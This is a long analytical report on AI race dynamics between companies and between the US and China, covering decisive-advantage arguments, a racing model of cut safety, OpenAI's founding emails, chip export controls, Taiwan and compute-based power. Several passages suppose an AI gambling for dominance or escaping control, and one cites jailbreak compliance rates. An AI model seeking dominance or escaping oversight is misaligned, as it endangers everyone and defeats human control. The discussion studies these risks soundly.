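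Bostrom acknowledged that human leaders might choose not to use a decisive advantage, since few people would risk destruction for an even chance of dominance. An AI without this aversion to risk might take the gamble.

Christiano agreed that a very fast takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but saw little reason to expect one otherwise. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that if AI makes research ten times as fast, a one-year lead becomes as large an advantage as a ten-year lead used to be. This argument requires the lead to stay a year long, but a follower whose research also speeds up tenfold could close the gap in about five weeks, at least if it can learn what the leader did.

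The reasoning from Good to Bostrom remains influential. In the critique *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that two of the most alarming forecasts of 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rest on this reasoning.

### A model of cutting corners

A race can be dangerous even if the winner does not want to dominate anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety.

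Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

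Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the follower stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning is then worth to it. The follower will therefore cut corners whenever

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

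The leader knows this and chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The formula gives the safest outcome in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win and slightly less if it wins itself, so it has no reason to cut safety further to win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5 and get just under 0.5, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. The two would then undercut each other until the leader's safety level fell to 0.2. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would allow full safety.

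Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they don't know even that, perhaps because nobody yet knows how hard AI is to build. In the second case, a team with one rival has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, but the risk of disaster also rises by *ε*/2. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), again with a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), with the same maximum.

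Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about either team's capability. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, such teams take full precautions, because the added risk of cutting corners would outweigh the better chance of winning. Information can therefore only make them less safe. Once both capabilities are public, the leader can take full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three-quarters, the follower knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win.

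When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. Races with only weak teams become rare as *µ* grows, while close races remain more common. Secrecy is therefore safer than openness at *µ* = 2, but not when both *µ* and enmity are low.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. At *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60% if the teams know nothing and from 42% to 67% if they know everything. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

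Teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the result about information does not necessarily count against Kreps's proposal that states watch each other's test results and computing use. Inspectors who could see both capabilities and precautions might help states enforce a minimum level of safety, which would remove the pressure to undercut each other on safety. The result is a better argument against public rankings of AI models, which show developers how close their rivals are but not how careful they have been.

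The 80% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. In practice, safety work does not always slow a developer down, and customers may prefer a reliable product. More importantly for a race over compute, the model assigns capability to teams at random, whereas real developers buy much of theirs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly criticizes the model for leaving out why anyone invests in the race, and offers a version of the prisoner's dilemma instead.

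### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

Some of OpenAI's founders worried from the start that the wrong people would develop advanced AI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

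Musk's main fear was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In a February 2016 email about how much to pay new recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a competitor, so the email is not evidence of what DeepMind intended.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for compute. In July the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. To raise the money, the founders discussed forming a for-profit company, and Musk asked for a majority stake and the post of chief executive.

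On 20 September, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, and thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

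OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to choose emails that made him look bad. A week earlier, Musk had written that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board. Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman, and in the same email they asked him why he wanted to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts how the struggle eventually led to Altman getting the job.

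The founders entered the race because they feared a dictatorship. To compete, they needed money for compute, and the man who might have provided it wanted control. All of this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

OpenAI tried to address the danger in its Charter, published in April 2018. It promised not to use AGI in ways that "unduly concentrate power" and warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

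In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this promise lowers OpenAI's enmity towards a careful rival to zero. OpenAI would then have no reason to undercut the rival, which could take full precautions. But the promise raises the same commitment problem for a company as for a state. The rival has to believe it, and OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough to qualify. The promise also requires almost no sacrifice from OpenAI until AGI is near, when keeping it would mean giving up the largest gain in the company's history.

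OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) does not repeat the clause, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding, a much weaker commitment than helping a competitor to win. He also warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

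### The danger of talking about a race

While OpenAI was preparing its Charter, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race can discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody is racing. They also warned that a real race could lead to neglected safety, war and concentrated power. They asked AI researchers to describe their work as a shared project for the common good.

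Race talk can do damage by increasing enmity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Anyone who believes this regards a rival's success as at least as bad as an AI disaster, so their enmity, *e*, is 1 or more. In the example with a lead of 0.1, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety level to 0.1 and increases the chance of disaster to 90%.

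But changing the language would not remove the reasons to race. OpenAI's founders wrote in private emails about competing with DeepMind before people in Washington were talking much about a race with China, and companies that want the same customers will compete whatever they call it. The critique of race talk is stronger for states, because they often have to guess what their rivals want. In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which covered farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI whose last step was a government project.

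Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper that challenges the belief that the United States and China were already racing to superintelligence. He also collaborated on the Transformer article, which traces how American technology executives promoted that belief from 2017. If the paper and the article are right, the US government could provoke the race it fears. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a collection of essays from Cambridge raises the same concern.

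Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he had reversed his position by 2025 and become a staunch advocate of winning the race. The two positions are compatible if the race will happen anyway and the more careful side can win, though leaders in both countries can believe that theirs is the more careful side.

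## Compute becomes the contested resource, 2018 to 2026

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race assigned each team's capability at random. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a developer could gain a good deal of capability by buying more compute.

In May 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and his colleague Danny Hernandez calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers measured how compute affected a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word of a text. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%.

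Ten times the compute improved loss by only 11%, but developers could predict the gain, and lower loss brought abilities that they had not specifically trained for. In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Investors now had a reason to pay for much bigger computers, and governments had something they could intercept. Algorithms spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs, whereas the best chips come from a few factories, and customs officers can stop shipments of them.

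### The American export controls

The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, and every advanced chip plant uses American tools. It used this power in 2020 to cut off Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from TSMC, when its main worry was Huawei's telecoms equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

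In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips or the machines to make them, and it would normally refuse those licences. The rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as its banned A100 but exchanged data at two-thirds of the speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the data-exchange limit with limits based on total computing performance and performance per area of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

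The Biden administration's last attempt to control chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the planned replacement remained unclear, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This left doubt about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needed a licence to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department settled the question with guidance that such licences had been required since 2023.

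The Trump administration changed its policy on direct chip sales to China several times. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December the president announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. The government collects this share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

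Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and take customers away from Huawei. Opponents worry about the quantities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese officials apparently took the supporters' argument seriously, because they tried to limit the purchases. They told some companies they would approve H200s only in special cases such as university research, according to eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*.

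A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country. The Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026, with a rule that also rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

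The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving an executive of the Chinese company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

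### China's chips and minerals

China has tried to replace American chips, mainly through Huawei, but remains far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip also has only about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's total output, measured in computing power, is roughly 25 times as large. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines needed to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does, so Huawei is making chips bigger, wiring thousands of them together and planning to stack their circuits in layers.

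Memory is the other bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In September 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

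Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus had compute equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and about as much as the world's largest site had in August 2024.

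One pair of data centres is weak evidence of how the two countries compare, though, and Chinese developers also use foreign chips. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, the restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than five times as much power as Horinger's AI buildings can supply, and they do more computing per watt.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, it has required exporters to have a licence for seven of these metals. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips.

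Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce within weeks. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later, the United States announced the rule on rented chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

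The United States presented its first controls as a narrow defence against Chinese military AI. The 2026 rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models at all, which looks to Beijing like an attempt to hold the whole country back. China's rare-earth controls alarm other governments in the same way. Both countries are spending heavily to do without each other, and as they succeed, each will have less to lose from cutting the other off.

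### The build-out in America and the Gulf

Most of the new compute is American. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute in a single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect such infrastructure to shape the global balance of power, and argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in building it.

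Electricity is the main physical obstacle in America and China's main advantage, since China generates more than twice as much. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that the extra power could help China narrow the gap. But power without good chips produces little compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all American data centres at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China's at over 24. America's lead in capacity is therefore little more than two to one, far smaller than any recent estimate of its lead in AI compute.

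Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can offer cheap energy, quick permits and a lot of money. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a main user. That November the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi state company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. Each full purchase would provide slightly more compute than there is at Horinger, using Cottier and Bye's conversion of 2.5 H100s per chip.

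For Washington, these deals tie two rich states to American technology before Huawei can supply them. They also put large amounts of compute in these states, both of them monarchies where no national legislature has real power over the ruler. A host government can tax a data centre, cut off its power or seize it, so the American companies that run these sites do not fully control them.

### Taiwan

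TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. Taiwanese officials have called TSMC's plants a "silicon shield". An invasion would probably wreck them, and even intact plants would soon stop without ASML's spare parts, Japanese chemicals and the engineers who run them. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. China would suffer badly, since it spends more on imported chips than on imported oil, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island.

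TSMC's plants also make Taiwan the place where China could do the most damage to American AI. Export controls already stop China from buying TSMC's best AI chips, so it would lose less AI compute than the United States if production ended. A blockade might be enough to stop it, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and normally stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. In terms of Fearon's theory of preventive war, tighter export controls reduce what China would lose by fighting. If its leaders believe that American AI will soon leave them at America's mercy, they also have more to lose by waiting.

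Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat would deter a government that wants chips from those plants, but not one that mainly wants to deny the chips to the United States.

However, stopping TSMC would be a slow way for China to catch up. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and at its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 25 years to produce as much compute as Nvidia makes in 2026 alone. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year, it would need more than four years. China would also risk war with a nuclear power. Its claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip plants, which seem more likely to affect when a war starts than to cause it.

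TSMC has pledged $165 billion for plants and research in Arizona. This reduces what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, but it also reduces what the United States would lose in an attack, and some Taiwanese fear that this would make Americans less willing to defend them.

### How a compute lead could become power

The United States has more compute than China. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 paper for the research group Forethought, puts the advantage at about nine to one, while Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Parrack wanted to show that the United States could safely slow its AI research, but his paper also contains one of the clearest accounts of how compute turns into power.

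One benefit of more compute is faster research, because a company can run more experiments and employ more AI researchers at the same time. The gain is less than proportional, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Several companies share each country's compute, so Parrack compares one leading American developer with one Chinese counterpart and finds that the American developer has about 3.5 times as much. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed.

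Suppose the two developers start at the same level and neither learns from the other. After a year, the American developer has done what would take its competitor almost 23 months, so it leads by about 11 months of the competitor's work. In this example, a country could build up a large lead without better ideas.

Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. Copies of a model that answer customers or check software can work independently, so nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies. Parrack suggests that this would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty of compute left for the rest of the economy.

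He also considers what happens if China puts half of its compute into research. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, China would have 0.5 left for other uses. One American developer could match the research effort with 0.5, leaving America 8.5, or 17 times what China has left. But American companies compete and keep their results from each other. If four of them each used 0.5 for research, America would have 7 left, or 14 times what China has left.

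Multiplying the number of AI workers by nine would multiply output by less than nine, because an economy also needs factories, materials and energy. In standard growth models, the effect of extra labour depends on labour's share of income, which is about half worldwide. On that basis, multiplying all labour by nine while everything else stayed the same would multiply output by 9^0.5, or 3. In cyber defence, copies of one model may also have the same blind spots and so miss the same flaws.

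### What a follower can copy

The best American models are so far only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, though the gap should be growing steadily if compute gives a lasting lead in research. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. Wang estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. The true gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

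If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, a developer with 3.5 times less of it should be roughly six and a half months behind, and one with nine times less roughly 11 months behind. Wang's estimate of the gap is consistent with this. Raschka's is shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers are either using their compute better or copying.

China has ways to copy American AI. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one and gains much of its ability at a small fraction of the cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary published in November, names distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as China's three sources of help from American AI, and reports that Washington and the American developers moved against all three that month. Spies could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which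 can fit on a few hard drives. Parrack concedes that America's lead in AI is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it this way.

But a stolen model does not come with chips. China could have exactly the same AI as the United States and still run only about a ninth as many copies. Compute therefore gives a more secure lead in deployment than in research. The theory behind fears of a decisive strategic advantage depends on one side having much better AI, and running more copies of the same AI is a less dramatic advantage.

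### Invention, diffusion and dominance

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that the country with the best AI will necessarily gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power by spreading slowly across a whole economy. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machines to use. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be winning in chips and consumer electronics, but the United States was better at getting computers into other industries.

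If AI follows this pattern, the number of companies and public offices that use it well will matter more than a six-month lead in the best model. Ding has found that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, though its government has since made AI adoption a national goal. His argument implies that the largest training runs matter less relative to everyday use, but compute remains important because an economy that relies on AI needs a great many chips to run it.

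AI could spread much faster than electricity did. Factory owners needed decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while anyone with an internet connection can use a new model the day it is released. More importantly, AGI could do the work of the engineers whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies. Hospital rules, electricity grids and cautious managers also slow adoption, and AGI could not replace those as easily, so Ding's theory probably becomes weaker as AI improves but stays relevant.

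The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reached a similar conclusion about AGI itself. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and finds that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would still have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

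1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more control over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the other changes.

The list is useful because AGI could also make its owner weaker. A country whose AI escaped control might be the first to suffer, and one whose AI put millions out of work could face unrest that left it less able to act abroad. On the military route, AGI might quickly design a better missile, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, build the missile in large numbers and train people or machines to use it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's warning about the dangers of a Chinese lead, and asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination.

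This argument is strong against the view that the first country with AGI would win at once. It is weaker against the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which could make AGI much more capable before the other side caught up. CNAS calls its analysis "informed speculation", and nobody can yet test either view. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the second country still has time to catch up.

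### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also come to dominate by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson of Forethought examined this possibility in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI does most of the labor, a bigger economy can build more chips and robots, which do more research and build still more chips and robots. Its growth rate may then rise with its size, which would widen any initial lead.

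If two economies of size 2 and 1 each grow at an annual rate of 5% times their size, the larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. An economy that starts at size *Y* reaches 1/(1/*Y* − 0.05*t*) after *t* years. After five years the sizes are 4 and 1.3, and after nine years they are 20 and 1.8. The leader's share of the total has risen from 67% to 92%, although both economies follow the same rule and neither has harmed the other. The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size after ten years, so its growth has to slow before then.

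The United States produces about a quarter of world output, well short of the half that 80,000 Hours thinks an actor would need. But American companies own most of the world's compute, which could matter more than current income if AI labour became the main source of wealth.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading to other countries. Britain industrialised first, yet its share of world output peaked at around 9% in the nineteenth century, partly because other countries copied its machines and hired its engineers. AI models are easier to copy than steam engines. With growth on this scale, the leader would run short of land, minerals and energy, most of which are in other countries, unless it found a way to use resources in space.

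The leading country could try to extend export controls from chips to everything its AI invents. But it would lose much of its trade, and other countries could retaliate. The United States would be vulnerable to retaliation because it still depends on China for rare earths and on Dutch machines in Taiwanese factories for its chips.

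## The case for winning first and the pressure to deploy early, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, once AI had taken over AI research. That November a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

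### The case for a healthy lead

Aschenbrenner's military argument drew on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's large army within weeks and lost a few hundred soldiers. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Like Kokotajlo in 2019, he argued that AI would magnify a small lead by speeding up research, so a country a year or two ahead in AI could gain a lead of that size in weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he concluded that the leader in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He feared that a dictatorship with that advantage might never fall.

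He also argued that winning would be safer. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival risks losing its lead if it stops when its AI behaves strangely, but one that is two years ahead can spend six months finding out why. He wanted a "healthy lead" partly so that America could give some of it up. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports this argument, because the leader in it takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, Washington would then use its lead to negotiate an international agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading.

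Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where he expected tighter security but the government loosened its chip controls. This seriously weakens his plan, which relies on the government to protect the lead and then give part of it up. He also had money at stake, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial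 General Intelligence*.

Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that backed them, until their opponents were better off joining than resisting. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

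In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark replied that the plan was against America's own interests. He argued that developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would be the first to lose control. Current Affairs objected to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when the American government had just invaded another country. According to The Decoder, Amodei has since argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But the coalition would have to enforce that limit on itself, and its rivals would have little reason to trust it to do so.

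### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, set a target for the American lead over China in AI. In its first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and the lead is growing. In its second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China gains more from AI because it adopts the technology faster. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends on whether Washington stops Chinese developers from using smuggled or rented chips and distilling American models, and tightens its export controls on chipmaking machines.

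The paper's best evidence is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. It could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used bugs like these to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months is therefore a real advantage, even if it doesn't allow a country to disarm a nuclear power.

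Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of the top 13 had published any results of safety evaluations. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Such tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, but they are much weaker evidence about which country could control a superintelligence.

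Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, make its models harder to copy and help American companies sell AI abroad. The argument could still be right, and executives at Chinese AI companies have themselves complained that they lack chips. But the paper's evidence was probably chosen with these policies in mind.

Anthropic concedes that a close race would push companies to release models faster, without prudent safety measures, and could make governments reluctant to regulate. It presents this as a reason to get well ahead of China. However, American developers also race against each other. A two-year lead over China would give Anthropic no extra time for testing if OpenAI were two months behind. A national lead would make the companies more cautious only if they agreed to slow down or the government made them. The paper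 recommends neither, though Amodei called for a slowdown later that year.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race disastrous.

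If both are true, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then America would have no need to race. It also might not attack if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. Nor might it attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but if China had a good chance of winning, America would have no healthy lead to use for safety work. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the research.

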